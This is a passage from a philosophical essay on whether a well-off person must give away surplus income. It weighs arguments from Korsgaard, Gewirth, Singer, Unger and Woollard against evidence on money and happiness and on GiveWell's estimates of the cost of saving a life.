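The starting point is good, since even someone who cares only about money has to be alive and free to earn it. The weakest step is from 2 to 3. Burglars need the alarm to stay silent, but they can hope it does without thinking that anyone has a duty to keep it silent. Jan Narveson made the related objection that agents don't need rights in order to act, only enough non-interference from other people. He thought that wanting this for oneself does not commit a person to all the duties that Gewirth derived.

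Some critics object to the last step instead, and Korsgaard (1992) remarks in *The Sources of Normativity* that they always make the same objection to Gewirth and Nagel. Consistency, they argue, can force Ana to admit that a stranger's desires give the stranger reasons, just as hers give her reasons, but it cannot force her to treat the stranger's reasons as her own. The two might be permanently at odds, each with good reasons.

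Even if Gewirth's argument works, whether Ana may keep her whole salary depends on what the right to well-being includes. She may keep it if other people only have a right that she not take away their well-being, but not if they also have a right to her help when they lack what anyone needs in order to act.

### Korsgaard: reasons that people share

Korsgaard agrees that consistency is not enough. She adds that even if it were, it would give Ana the wrong kind of duty. Ana would owe it to herself to treat strangers well, in order to be consistent, but she would not owe anything to the strangers. Korsgaard's own argument therefore has a further step, which is that nobody's reasons are private in the first place:

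1. Ana cannot act without reasons, and she treats her own desires as reasons because she takes herself to matter. So she must value her own humanity.
2. Reasons cannot be private, any more than the meanings of words can. Whatever can bind Ana must be able to bind other people in the same way.
3. When other people speak to Ana, she cannot help hearing them as people whose needs and objections are reasons too.
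4. So other people's humanity gives her reasons, as her own does.

Premise 2 is based on an argument by Ludwig Wittgenstein, who imagined someone using the word "S" for a sensation that nobody else could identify. If "S" means whatever makes that person feel like saying "S", the person can never use it wrongly, and a word that nobody can use wrongly has no meaning. Korsgaard thinks the same is true of reasons, because it must be possible to fail to act on them.

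For premise 3, she asks what happens when somebody calls your name in the street. You can keep walking, but now you are ignoring someone. She also describes a student who comes to a teacher's door and asks to talk. The teacher has a letter to finish, so they agree on three o'clock tomorrow. It seems natural to say that they worked out together what to do. An egoist has to say that each of them privately consulted their own reasons and announced the result, until the announcements happened to match.

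Korsgaard considers two replies on the egoist's behalf. The first is that people are merely very susceptible to pressure from one another, and the second is that teachers and students have a special relationship. She answers the first with Nagel's point about resentment. She answers the second by arguing that if two people can really reason together within a relationship, there is no obvious reason why they can't outside one.

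These are good answers, but the comparison with language seems to prove less than she needs. On her own account, Wittgenstein ruled out a language that nobody else could ever learn, but not a personal one. The parallel conclusion is that Ana cannot have reasons that nobody else could understand. But people can understand a reason without having it themselves, as when a bidder at an auction knows exactly why her rival wants the painting and still bids against him.

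Korsgaard's view of ambition bears more directly on wealth and does not depend on that comparison. She thinks Nagel misdescribed the climber, since people rarely value their ambitions just because they have them. Suppose a scholar wants to write a book about Kant's ethics that every ethics class will have to read. She wouldn't want students to have to read it if it were bad. She thinks somebody should write a really good book on the subject, and she wants to be the one who does. Only that last wish is about her, and it does not give her a reason to stop a rival from writing the book first. Similarly, someone in love thinks somebody should make the person he loves happy, and very much wants to be the one who does.

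Climbing a mountain is a harder case, because nobody thinks the mountain needs to be climbed. But a climber can talk about the views, the struggle with the elements and the fears she has overcome, and a listener can come to see the point. So Korsgaard holds that an ambition can make a claim on other people without being good for the universe, because they should take it seriously out of respect for the person who has it. She calls this view "intersubjectivism" and contrasts it with realism, on which some things would be valuable even if nobody existed.

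Korsgaard's account gives a fairly clear test of a wish to be rich. If Ana wants the house for its light and quiet and for somewhere her friends can stay, other people can share her reasons. But if she wants to be richer than her colleagues, her wish looks more like the wish for a statue on campus. Korsgaard calls the statue wish a stupid piece of vanity, and thinks it may not give a reason even to the person who has it.

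But the account does not require Ana to be impartial. Korsgaard denies that reasons add up across different people. On her view, my happiness is good for me and yours is good for you, but the total is good for nobody. Nobody can act on everyone's reasons, so nobody has a duty to. The people with the best claim to Ana's help are those close by who need it immediately. This avoids consequentialism but has a serious drawback, since most people think that curing a hundred strangers matters more than curing one.

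Philosophers have also attacked premise 1, that Ana must value her own humanity if she values anything. *A Reconstruction of Korsgaard on Autonomy's Objective Value* (Erkan 2025) discusses three of them. Andrea Sangiovanni objects that even if valuing something means endorsing it on reflection, it doesn't follow that the capacity to endorse things is itself valuable. Rae Langton points out that a source need not share the qualities it produces, since people who paint things blue need not be blue, and chicken manure can produce good roses. Paul Guyer asks why someone who creates values by choosing should respect what other people choose, unless we already assume that she is moral. He prefers to say that freedom is valuable in itself.

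Erkan's defence builds on a suggestion by Langton. Normally, if something gets its value from outside, as an engagement ring does from the engagement, that value is not intrinsic. But when a person values herself, the relation is internal to her, so her value can be both conferred and intrinsic. Erkan adds that people form their commitments in relationships, where they recognise one another as responsible for their choices, and that this is how values become shared.

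This account may answer Langton's worry that nothing could have intrinsic value by having value conferred on it, but it does less to answer Guyer's. It explains how people who already recognise one another come to share values, whereas the difficult case is a stranger Ana has never met and could easily ignore. The account also implies that if everyone were so depressed that they valued nothing, there would be no values. Their suffering would surely still be bad, and Nagel's remark that pain is awful explains why more simply.

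### Value-first theories of reasons

Nagel's climber has an agent-relative reason, and such reasons are awkward for anyone who thinks that all reasons come from value. According to value-first theories, Ana has a reason to visit a friend in hospital because the visit would produce something valuable or be a good way of responding to something valuable. (Some philosophers reverse this and say that something is valuable just because people have reasons to favour it.) But if the value is agent-neutral, and so the same for everyone, it is hard to see why Ana should have a stronger reason to visit her friend than to visit the equally lonely patient across the corridor.

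One answer is that more good comes about if people look after their own friends, whom they know best. This answer fails when the patient across the corridor would enjoy Ana's visit slightly more than her friend would. Another answer is that the friend's recovery is good relative to Ana and less good relative to strangers. But if a theory includes goodness relative to a person, egoists can use it too, by claiming that only Ana's own happiness is good relative to her.

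A more ambitious answer holds that all value is agent-neutral and explains Ana's extra reason to visit her friend through second-order responses, which are responses to the value of one's own responses. Her friend's welfare matters no matter whose friend he is. Caring about him is an appropriate response to that value, and responding appropriately to value is itself valuable. When Ana visits him, she responds both to his welfare and to the value of her own caring. A stranger might admire her caring but cannot act from it, so only Ana has the extra reason, even though it comes entirely from neutral value.

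But other people's caring is just as valuable. If Ana could get five people to visit their friends by neglecting her own, she would seem to have more reason to do that. A value-first theorist can avoid this result by denying that the right response to a value is always to produce as much of it as possible, and holding that sometimes the right response to the value of caring is just to care.

The theorist could probably say something similar about sailing or bringing up a niece. It would be harder to say about money, which hardly anyone thinks people should care about for its own sake, so a defence of Ana's salary along these lines would have to mention what she wants the money for.

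### From a reason to an obligation

Suppose that one of these arguments succeeds, and Ana has a reason to benefit strangers. It does not yet follow that she would do wrong by keeping the $100,000. Korsgaard has a homely example of the difference. A philosophy professor can give any student excellent reasons to take a course in logic, but she can require it only of students in her own department. The bare fact that something is a good idea does not make it compulsory. (Korsgaard thinks that people make moral requirements binding on themselves, by reflecting on what they are about to do.)

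Consequentialists derive obligation directly from value. Löschke (2017), in *The Value of Caring*, describes the classical version, on which people have stronger reason to do an act the more value it would bring about, and are always required to do what they have most reason to do. Both steps are open to question. The strength of Ana's reason to keep a promise might not depend on how much good she would do by keeping it. And she might have most reason to spend her holidays nursing plague victims, yet do nothing wrong if she goes sailing instead.

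In *Principia Ethica*, Moore tried to make the connection true by definition, claiming that "duty" means the act that will cause the most good. According to Skelton, Bertrand Russell used one of Moore's own arguments against this definition. Moore had argued that "good" cannot mean "pleasant", because one can know that something is pleasant and still sensibly ask whether it is good. Russell replied that one can likewise know that an act would do the most good and still sensibly ask whether it is a duty. Moore accepted the objection and later said that the connection was self-evident.

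Ana is not necessarily free to ignore her reason. Kagan (1984), in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, complained that most moral philosophers accept a permission to do less than the best "without even a word in its defense". Nearly everyone believes in such a permission, but that does not justify it. If Ana admits that her reason to give the money away is stronger than her reasons for keeping it, she owes some explanation of why she may keep it anyway.

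Even if an argument showed that Ana had an obligation to others, it might not establish how much she owed. Sidgwick would have her count other people's happiness equally with her own, which could require her to give away nearly everything she has, but his conclusion depends on the premise about aiming at good in general, which Broad's egoist rejects. Gewirth's argument would entitle other people only to what they need in order to act. Nagel's allows Ana's own reasons some independent force but doesn't specify how much, and the awfulness of pain is a reason for her to give away her last $100 as well as her first.

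## How much good does extra money do its owner, and how much could it do others?

How much Ana owes depends partly on the factual claim that her extra $100,000 would do far more for very poor people than for her. Nearly everyone accepts some version of this claim. A hundred dollars means more to a parent who is short of the rent than to a millionaire. Economists call this diminishing marginal utility. Marginal utility is the welfare a person gets from one more dollar, and it diminishes as the person gets richer.

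### Putting numbers on a dollar

The simplest model in common use is *u* = ln(*c*), where *u* is a person's welfare, *c* is their yearly consumption and ln is the natural logarithm. One more dollar adds about 1/*c* to welfare, so it adds about 80 times as much for someone living on $1,000 a year as for someone living on $80,000. A given percentage rise in consumption adds the same amount of welfare however rich the person is.

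If Ana takes the trading job and spends everything, her consumption rises from $80,000 to $180,000, and she gains

ln(180,000) − ln(80,000) = ln(2.25) ≈ 0.81.

If she gives $1,000 to each of 100 people who live on $1,000 a year, each of them consumes twice as much that year, and together they gain

100 × ln(2) ≈ 69.

That is roughly 85 times as much. If half the money were lost along the way, so that each person got only $500, it would still be about 50 times as much.

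The logarithm is one member of a family of models with "constant relative risk aversion", so called because economists also use them to describe attitudes to gambles. In these models an extra dollar is worth 1/*c*^η, and the number η (eta) sets how quickly its value falls as people get richer. The logarithmic model has η = 1. Ana's ratio changes enormously with η:

| η | Value of an extra dollar when consumption halves | Gain to the 100 people, divided by Ana's gain |
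| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | unchanged | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.4 times as much | about 9 |
| 1 | 2 times as much | about 85 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 times as much | about 790 |
| 2 | 4 times as much | 7,200 |

In 2008 the economists Richard Layard, Guy Mayraz and Stephen Nickell used happiness surveys to estimate η at about 1.26, which would make Ana's ratio about 270. The 85 is therefore only a rough estimate. But η would have to be well below 0.5 before her own spending did nearly as much good as the gift.

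The model also assumes that everyone's welfare depends on consumption in the same way, but Ana may benefit more from money than other people do. Even if she got ten times as much out of any given percentage rise in consumption, the logarithmic ratio would still be above eight.

Many people live on less than $1,000 a year. According to the World Bank's *The extreme poor are being left behind in a growing world*, people in extreme poverty consume $1.95 a day on average in 2026, or about $710 a year, while the average person in the world consumes $22 a day. The bank adjusts these figures for local prices, so each dollar represents what a dollar would buy in the United States. An actual dollar usually buys more than that in a poor country. The American charity evaluator GiveWell (2023) calculates that for someone living on $2.15 a day, an older poverty line, each dollar of cash buys about 0.003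 of a doubling of consumption, so a whole doubling costs around $330. At that price Ana could pay for 300 doublings, and the logarithmic ratio would be about 250.

### Does more money make people happier?

The case for the model depends on evidence that welfare follows it. In 2010 the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton published an analysis of about 450,000 answers to a Gallup survey of Americans. When people rated their lives as a whole on a ladder from 0 to 10, the ratings kept rising with income. Their answers about the previous day, such as whether they had smiled a lot or felt stressed, also improved with income, but only up to somewhere between $60,000 and $90,000. This finding became the popular claim that money buys no more happiness beyond $75,000.

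Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income*, found no such plateau. He used a phone app to ask 33,391 employed American adults at random moments how they felt right then, and collected over a million answers on a continuous scale. Average well-being rose linearly with the logarithm of income, as steeply above $80,000 as below it.

The two sides then reanalysed his data together, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as mediator. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023) report in *Income and emotional well-being* that the plateau exists, but only among the least happy 20% of people. For them, as Knowledge at Wharton explains, happiness rises until about $100,000 and then stops. It rises steadily for people in the middle, and for the happiest group it rises faster above $100,000. Their explanation for the 2010 result is that most people give the cheerful answer to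 yes-or-no questions about yesterday, so Gallup's questions separated the miserable from everyone else but not the content from the delighted. (Deaton took no part in the reanalysis, and a note in the paper warns readers not to assume that he endorses it.)

Newspapers reported this as proof that money buys happiness, and it does in the sense that happiness doesn't generally stop rising at $75,000. But happiness rises in a straight line with the *logarithm* of income, so the returns diminish. Each doubling of income goes with the same rise in happiness, which means each further rise takes twice as much extra money as the last. The effect is also small, since median happiness in the reanalysis differed by only about five points on a 100-point scale between households on $15,000 and households on $250,000. At that rate, multiplying an income by 2.25, as Ana would, goes with a difference of about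 a point and a half. If she is among the least happy fifth, most of her extra pay might do nothing for her mood.

Killingsworth later compared his data with older surveys of millionaires and of people on the *Forbes* list of the richest Americans. In results he released in 2024, the rich averaged between 5.5 and 6 on a seven-point scale of life satisfaction, compared with about 4.6 for people earning around $100,000. So the very wealthy seem more satisfied than people who are comfortably off. The evidence is thin, though, because one of the surveys dates from the 1980s and covered only 49 rich people, and the surveys of the rich classified them by wealth rather than income.

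None of these surveys can show that the money made people happier. Cheerful, healthy people may earn more because they are cheerful and healthy, and well-paid jobs often offer more freedom and more interesting work. Ana might also enjoy her salary partly because it is higher than her neighbours', in which case some of her gain comes at their expense.

Studies of people who receive money by luck give better evidence about cause. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed Swedish lottery players five to 22 years after they won. Winners of large prizes were more satisfied with their lives than winners of small ones, but the effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller and uncertain. In an experiment that Ryan Dwyer and Elizabeth Dunn published in 2022, two wealthy donors gave $10,000 to each of 200 people in seven countries. The recipients became happier, including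 those with household incomes as high as $123,000, but people in the lower-income countries gained three times as much happiness as those in the higher-income ones.

Three times is far less than 85 times. But the experimenters recruited English speakers on Twitter, so few of the recipients were likely to be living on two dollars a day. A happiness score may also miss much of what money does for the very poor. Someone who can now feed her children every day might rate her happiness only a point or two higher, and a survey can't record the loss to a child who has died of malaria.

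### How many people are that poor?

The World Bank's *Poverty, Prosperity, and Planet Report* (2026) projects that 811 million people, about one in ten, live on less than $3.00 a day in 2026, a share it describes as unchanged since 2019. It projects that another 2.9 billion or so live on between $3.00 and $8.30 a day, most of them one shock away from falling back. For 2024, the latest year with enough survey data, the World Bank (2026) estimates that 824 million people lived on less than $3.00 a day.

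Extreme poverty has fallen a lot over the longer term. About 60% of the world's population was extremely poor in 1950, according to the World Bank's *Five facts about extreme poverty in the world in long time horizon*. Much of the fall came from economic growth in Asia, above all in China and India, and very little of that growth was due to donations. Extreme poverty is now concentrated in Sub-Saharan Africa and in countries with wars or weak governments, where growth has been slow.

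### The price of a life

Ana could also pay for health care instead of handing out cash. GiveWell (2021, last updated November 2025) estimates the average cost of saving a life through each of its four top programmes, based on grants from 2022 to 2024. The estimates are $3,500 for vitamin A supplements, $4,000 for preventive malaria medicine, $4,500 for small payments to parents who have their babies vaccinated, and $5,500 for mosquito nets. At these rates, $100,000 would save between 18 and 28 lives, nearly all of them young children's.

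A bed net costs only about $6, but a donor has to pay for a great many nets to prevent one death, because most children who get a net would have survived without it. The total cost often surprises people, and charities have encouraged the confusion by advertising that a $10 net saves a life.

*How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?* (GiveWell, 2024) works through one grant for malaria medicine in Nigeria. A monthly course costs $1.37 and the average child gets 4.4 of them, which comes to about $6 per child. About 70% of malaria deaths happen during the months when children take the medicine, and it prevents an estimated 46% of those, so treatment cuts a child's risk of dying of malaria that year by about a third (70% × 46%). If six in every thousand children would otherwise have died of malaria, treating a thousand children costs about $6,000 and saves about two of them, or $3,000 a life.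 GiveWell's own estimate was also $3,000, after further adjustments for factors such as what other funders would have done with their money.

The most uncertain input is often how many children would have died anyway, because many poor countries do not register deaths reliably. GiveWell staff spent several months looking for mistakes in their own research. *What We Learned From Red Teaming Our Top Charities* (2024) reports that two standard sources on child deaths in Nigerian states were negatively correlated, so the states that looked worst in one tended to look better in the other. For malaria deaths among young children in Chad, one source's figure was about two and a half times the other's. Errors like these can make a programme look better or worse than it is.

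A second problem is estimating what would have happened without the donation. GiveWell had assumed, based on trials from about 30 years ago, that only 5% of people would get a net from somewhere else. Its staff later guessed that clinics in the Democratic Republic of the Congo would reach 25 to 50% of children under three, which would make the nets 15 to 30% less cost-effective there. A donation can also free another funder to spend its money elsewhere, so if Ana pays for malaria medicine in Nigeria, she might in effect be buying nets in another country.

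Estimates of lives saved may also be too high because the same frail children might be "saved" every year. GiveWell's *Are our Top Charities saving the same lives each year?* calculates that a five-year programme would, at worst, save 80% fewer lives than the model implies, if it always rescued the same children. The likely overestimate is only about 10%, according to a summary of the analysis, because most of the danger comes in the first year or two of life.

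The cheapest of the four programmes is also the least certain. GiveWell's staff had fundamental doubts about how much vitamin A still reduces child deaths, and a critic later told them that the review of trials they relied on showed signs of publication bias, the tendency of journals to print successes and leave out failures. GiveWell calls its numbers "extremely rough" and warns against taking them literally. It has good reason to be careful, because in 2011 it checked a published estimate it had been relying on and found that errors had thrown the figure off by a factor of about 100 (GiveWell 2017).

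Ana's next donation will probably do less good than the average past donation, because donors tend to fund the best opportunities first. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, says that new money from Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker, will lower the value of each further dollar. Reid still expects more good opportunities than the money can cover. Malaria alone killed about 610,000 people in 2024. The comparison with Ana's own spending also allows for a large error in GiveWell's estimate of the cost of saving a life. If the true cost is ten times that estimate, her $100,000 would still save about two people every year.

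### Does aid work?

By the World Bank's figures, the average person in extreme poverty is about a dollar a day short of the poverty line. Making up the difference for all 811 million would take about 0.5% of world consumption. These figures don't show that poverty persists only because rich people are stingy.

Deaton, who co-wrote the 2010 happiness paper, calls this the "aid illusion". In *The Great Escape* (2013) he argues that countries stay poor mainly because of bad government and weak institutions, and that aid can make these worse. A government that needs taxes has to give its citizens something in return, such as courts, schools and clinics. If foreigners pay its bills, it can ignore its citizens. A well-run country will probably grow without much aid, while aid to a badly run one may keep bad rulers in power. William Easterly, another economist, complained in *The White Man's Burden*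 (2006) that the West had spent $2.3 trillion on aid over five decades without getting twelve-cent malaria medicines to the children who needed them.

These are serious objections to aid that goes to governments, but they apply less well to what Ana would be paying for. Easterly's example is even a reason to fund the programme in Nigeria, which gets cheap malaria medicine to children. Deaton accepts that outside money has saved millions of lives through vaccination and disease control, but he doubts whether outsiders can build a health system or make a country prosperous.

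Randomized trials support that more limited claim. Researchers choose by lot which villages or families get help first, so later differences are probably due to the help. A 2018 Cochrane review pooled five trials with about 200,000 participants and found that insecticide-treated nets reduced child deaths from all causes by 17%. In Kenya, Dennis Egger and colleagues studied one-off gifts of about $1,000 to more than 10,500 poor households across 653 villages. Families who received nothing also became better off, because the recipients spent money at local businesses. Prices hardly rose, and each dollar given raised local economic activity by about $2.50. When researchers later counted births and deaths in the area, they found 48% fewer infant deaths among families who got the money. GiveWell has since raised its rating of GiveDirectly, the charity that ran the scheme, to three or four times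 its earlier level.

Deaton has also criticized the way people use such trials, because something that worked in one place may fail in another. There is some evidence of this even for malaria medicine. GiveWell's *Seasonal Malaria Chemoprevention* (2024) mentions a study of large programmes that found smaller effects than the trials had. Trials are also bad at detecting the harm that worries him most. If foreign donors run the malaria campaigns for twenty years, a health ministry may never learn to run them, and a trial that compares villages after eighteen months would not show this. GiveWell's staff have listed whether their campaigns weaken ordinary clinics as a question still to investigate.

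Cash avoids part of this problem, since it goes straight to families and replaces no public service. A donor persuaded by Deaton could therefore give cash or fund research on a malaria vaccine, which Deaton considers a better use of rich countries' money than aid to governments. His argument gives much less support to the conclusion that Ana's $100,000 does the most good when she spends it on herself.

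## If everyone's welfare counts equally, how much must the well-off give up?

Ana's $100,000 would do far more for very poor people than for her, but concluding that she ought to give it away also requires a moral principle. Singer (1972) proposed the best-known one in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*. He wrote it in November 1971, when poverty, a cyclone and a civil war had turned at least nine million people in East Bengal, now Bangladesh, into refugees. Keeping them alive for a year would cost an estimated £464 million, and the world had given about £65 million. Britain had given less than £15 million, while its share of the cost of developing Concorde, a supersonic airliner, had already passed £275 million.

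His argument goes roughly like this:

1. It is bad when people suffer or die because they can't get enough to eat, somewhere to live or treatment when they are ill.
2. If people can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it.
3. Well-off people can prevent some of this suffering and death by giving money, and would sacrifice nothing comparable.
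4. So they ought to give the money, and it is wrong of them not to.

Doing something that is wrong in itself counts as a comparable sacrifice, so premise 2 never requires Ana to rob a client to pay for malaria medicine. People who believe in moral constraints can therefore accept the premise.

Counting everyone's welfare equally is extremely demanding. Ana, a trader, would have to keep giving until one more gift would cause her or her dependants as much suffering as it relieved. Singer accepts that this would leave a donor living much like a Bengali refugee. In practice, Ana could stop somewhat earlier, because if she were hungry and exhausted she would soon lose the job that pays for her gifts. But she would be keeping that money only so that she could give more over time.

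Singer also offers a moderate version of premise 2, under which people ought to prevent something *very* bad if they can do so without sacrificing anything morally *significant*. He thinks the strong version is correct, but that even the moderate one would transform ordinary life. Someone whose old clothes are warm enough gives up nothing significant by wearing them instead of buying new ones to look well dressed, so even the moderate version makes it a duty to send the money to famine relief.

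### What the drowning child can support

In Singer's example, a passer-by can save a child drowning in a pond but will get his clothes muddy, and almost everyone agrees that he must save the child.

The example supports the moderate version at most. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, supporting the strong version would require a case in which someone was clearly obliged to lose both legs to save the child, or to die to save two children, and it is not clear that anyone is obliged to do that. A person can condemn the man who lets the child drown to protect his trousers and still think that Ana may stop giving long before she is as poor as the people she helps.

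The moderate version has its own weakness, as the philosopher John Arthur pointed out. It depends on what counts as morally significant, and someone could claim that dressing well does. In a later postscript, Singer grants that this claim is not obviously irrational. He replies that most people admit they spend a lot on things they themselves consider morally insignificant. But he agrees that the moderate version makes the duty too easy to avoid.

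The pond example therefore supports a version of the principle that Singer considers too weak. For the strong version he relies on impartiality, arguing that people may not give their own interests extra weight just because they are their own. It may be useful for people to look after their own lives first, but he thinks mass starvation overrides this arrangement. Anyone who believes in a personal prerogative will reject this argument, whatever they think about the pond.

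### Unger's vintage sedan

In *Living High and Letting Die*, the American philosopher Peter Unger (1996) tried to strengthen the argument with a more expensive rescue. He asks you to imagine that your one luxury is a vintage Mercedes, which you have lovingly restored. You meet a man who has badly cut his leg on barbed wire while trespassing to watch birds. He will lose the leg unless you drive him to a hospital fifty miles away, but his blood would ruin the leather seats, which would cost over $5,000 to replace. Most people think it would be seriously wrong to drive off and let him lose the leg.

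In a second case, UNICEF writes to ask for $100, which would save more than thirty children's lives. You throw the letter away, and most people see nothing wrong with that. Yet the sedan's owner would have had to pay fifty times as much to save one man's leg, and that man was largely to blame for his own trouble.

Unger assumed that saving a life costs about $3, which he admitted might be too low. The real cost is much higher, but the comparison still holds because, on GiveWell's figures, saving a child costs about as much as the new upholstery.

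To find out what drives these reactions, Unger changed the cases one feature at a time and asked students, colleagues and friends what they thought. He also tried to have psychologists test the cases properly, but could not find a graduate student to do it. He concluded that people condemn a refusal to help when the need is conspicuous and excuse it when the need is easy to ignore. But conspicuousness has no moral weight of its own. If you could save either ninety-nine strangers whose plight was vivid or a hundred whose plight was not, you ought to save the hundred. He therefore thinks the lenient reaction to the letter is a distortion, and that throwing it away is at least as bad as driving off.

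In *On the Appeal to Intuitions in Ethics*, Singer describes the book as partly an attempt to tighten his own argument, and says he has always thought it plainly mistaken to test moral theories against intuitions. This is slightly awkward because he invented the pond case, and if reactions to the letter are unreliable, reactions to the pond and the sedan may be too. Unger answers that people's more general convictions, such as that a death matters no less for being far away, agree with the harsh reactions. That is a reasonable answer, but it means the argument depends mostly on those convictions.

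In his last chapter, Unger argues that the meaning of moral words shifts with context, so that in ordinary conversation people can speak truly when they say they have no obligation to distant children. Feldman (1998), in *Review of Peter Unger, Living High and Letting Die*, objects that this undermines the rest of the book, and it does seem to. But someone could drop this theory of moral words and keep the argument from the cases.

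### Is charity different from rescue?

Many people think a donation differs from a rescue in some way that matters. The most obvious difference is distance. Singer thinks distance in itself cannot matter. He grants that people may know better how to help a neighbour, but thinks relief workers on the spot have largely removed that advantage. Unger moves the injured man ten miles away, so he has to ask for help over a CB radio, and most people still condemn the driver who refuses. They do not condemn a holidaymaker in Haiti who ignores a letter from UNICEF, even though some of the children a donation would save are just over the wall.

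Frances Kamm, an American philosopher, thinks distance matters. In two of her cases, you alone can save a drowning child, by putting $500 into a machine that scoops the child out. She thinks your duty is stronger if the pond is close by than if it is in a distant part of the country. According to the University of Southampton's *Charity Obligations*, she explains this by saying that near things loom larger from a human being's point of view. She holds that morality allows people to act from that point of view, and that if they do, they acquire strong duties to those nearby. Unger could agree that near things loom larger, since that is more or less how he explains the mistake. Kamm needs to show that this point of view deserves respect when a life depends on it, and the machine cases alone don't show that.

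The passer-by can also see which child he is saving, while Ana will never know who lived because of her. This seems to matter less. Unger imagines a charity that uses a $200 donation to save one particular child and sends the donor that child's name and photograph. People still think it is fine to refuse. He also imagines a shipwreck close to shore, with hundreds of people in the water and too few boats. If you took yours out, nobody could tell which survivors you had saved, but staying in dock to protect the wood trim still seems very wrong.

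Singer argues that the man at the pond obviously wouldn't be excused if he saw others standing around doing nothing. A subtler excuse is that if everyone in similar circumstances gave £5, the refugees would have enough, so nobody has to give more than £5. Singer replies that this would follow only if everyone else actually gave £5, and they don't. His view wouldn't lead everyone to give far too much either, because people who know that others are giving can take that into account and give less. Unger adds three richer drivers to the radio case, all closer to the injured man and all unwilling to help, and finds that people still blame the fourth driver.

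The last difference is that the child in the pond is in an emergency, whereas extreme poverty goes on year after year. Unger thinks that, if anything, this counts in favour of helping the poor, because the man at the crossroads had a reasonable life until that afternoon and the children never had one. When he changes the letter to ask for help after a hurricane, people still excuse those who throw it away.

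Fiona Woollard, a British philosopher, combines several of these factors in *Doing and Allowing Harm* (2015). She thinks people must make substantial sacrifices for strangers when they are personally involved in an emergency. Crisp, who disputes her view, lists three ways of becoming involved, any one of which is normally enough: being near the victims, being the only person who can help, and having a personal encounter with them.

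Her view fits Unger's cases surprisingly well. The man on the radio is far away, but he pleads with the driver in person. The people in the water are anonymous but close. The children behind the wall in Haiti are also close, but their poverty is not a sudden emergency. The hurricane is an emergency, but the donor only reads about it. Removing one factor at a time cannot refute a view on which any of several factors is enough. A better test would be a hurricane that hit the children behind the wall, and it is not obvious that most people would excuse the holidaymaker then.

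Woollard's view fits people's reactions, and she also offers a justification for them, which Blair (2015) explains in *Fiona Woollard, Doing and Allowing Harm*. A car is not really yours if you have to check whether anyone needs it more before you drive it to work. The same goes for your body and your time. Emergencies are rare, so you can have a duty to save a drowning child even if you break an arm doing it, and still be in charge of your own life. A duty to make that kind of sacrifice for every child in need would leave you with very little that was yours.

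This is a good reason to limit what people must give up over a lifetime, but it does not excuse Ana from giving. Woollard also requires regular contributions to meet ongoing need, which Blair takes to mean fairly small portions of one's income. It is unclear why they should be small in Ana's case, since she would still control her body, her evenings and $80,000 a year if she gave away the whole $100,000.

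Singer, Unger and, more recently, Theron Pummer deny that any of the differences matters, alone or in combination. They find one case hard to handle. Suppose Ana passes a drowning child on her way to make a donation that cannot wait and will save two lives. If rescuing the child were just another way of doing good, she would have to keep going, but many people think she must stop. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Woollard and others conclude there is a separate duty of rescue, stronger than the general duty of beneficence. If they are right, people can agree that they must save a child drowning in a pond without being committed to an equally strong duty to donate.

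Unger could reply that the child at Ana's feet is simply more conspicuous than the other two, and his case of the ninety-nine and the hundred gives this some support. But accepting that reply would mean giving up a judgment many people feel very sure about, and it seems better to accept that rescue is special. Even so, a duty can give way to a stronger one and still be a duty, as when someone breaks a promise to meet a friend because she has to take a neighbour to hospital. The case shows that Ana's duty to donate may give way to saving a drowning child, but in her actual life the alternative to donating is a house by the sea.

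### Can an impartial view ask for less in practice?

Some consequentialists accept that everyone's welfare counts equally but deny that this requires large sacrifices. Sidgwick argued that people know their own needs best, and know the needs of their family and friends better than those of strangers, so they usually do the most good close to home. This is often true of presents and advice. But Ana does not need to know much about a family living on two dollars a day to see that $1,000 would help them more than it would help her. If she gives them cash, they can use their own knowledge of what they need, so Sidgwick's argument then supports the gift.

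Sidgwick and Urmson also worried that if a moral code is too demanding, people will stop obeying any of it. Singer replies that what people find possible depends heavily on what those around them do and expect. In a society where a rich man who gives 5% seems very generous, giving half sounds absurd. He adds that the worry is about what to demand of other people, not about what one ought to do oneself.

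R. M. Hare and Derek Parfit distinguished which acts are right from how people should decide what to do. Someone who tried to work out the best act every time would make many mistakes, often in her own favour. She would probably do more good by following a few simple rules she could stick to. Ana might give a tenth of her pay for forty years, but if she resolved to give away everything beyond bare necessities, she might abandon the plan within months.

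A tenth is probably not the best rule that Ana could keep, though. "Live on $80,000 and give away the rest" is just as simple, she could set up a standing order to follow it, and she already lives well on that amount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the best rule may be especially demanding when few other people are helping. A second difficulty is that the rules only tell Ana how to decide. If she follows the best rule and keeps money that would have done more good elsewhere, these consequentialists still consider her act wrong, even if nobody should blame her. Parfit called this "blameless wrongdoing". People who object to the demands of consequentialism usually want to hear that keeping the money is not wrong at all.

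The American philosopher Peter Railton applied a similar idea to character in *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984). In his example, Juan and Linda are married but live in different cities. Linda sounds depressed, so Juan makes an extra trip to see her, though the fare could have helped Oxfam dig a well for a village. Railton allows that the trip may be the wrong act. But if Juan were the kind of man who would send the money instead, he would probably be a worse husband and perhaps do less good over his life. A good consequentialist may therefore have deep attachments to particular people and projects, and act on them without calculating, provided he would change his life if he came to think it was morally indefensible.

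This account is persuasive about why Ana should not calculate before she visits her sister, but much less so about why she should keep the $100,000. She could love the same people and sail on the same weekends while living on $80,000, as many affectionate people do on less. To defend keeping the money, she would have to show that she could not lose her desire for it without also losing her better qualities. Railton thought that how far morality disrupts a person's life depends on how bad the world is and how little other people are doing about it, so in a world with less poverty, Ana might have to change very little.

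### Narveson's alternative

Jan Narveson rejects the argument's starting point and thinks Ana owes distant strangers no aid. In *We Don't Owe Them a Thing!* (2003), he treats giving as admirable, but as charity rather than justice, so nobody may force Ana to give, and strangers have no grounds for complaint if she doesn't.

This view is appealing partly because it forbids others to take Ana's wages. But even if nobody may force her to give, refusing could still be wrong. It can be wrong for a man not to visit his dying mother, or not to keep his promise to help a friend move house, even though nobody may force him to.

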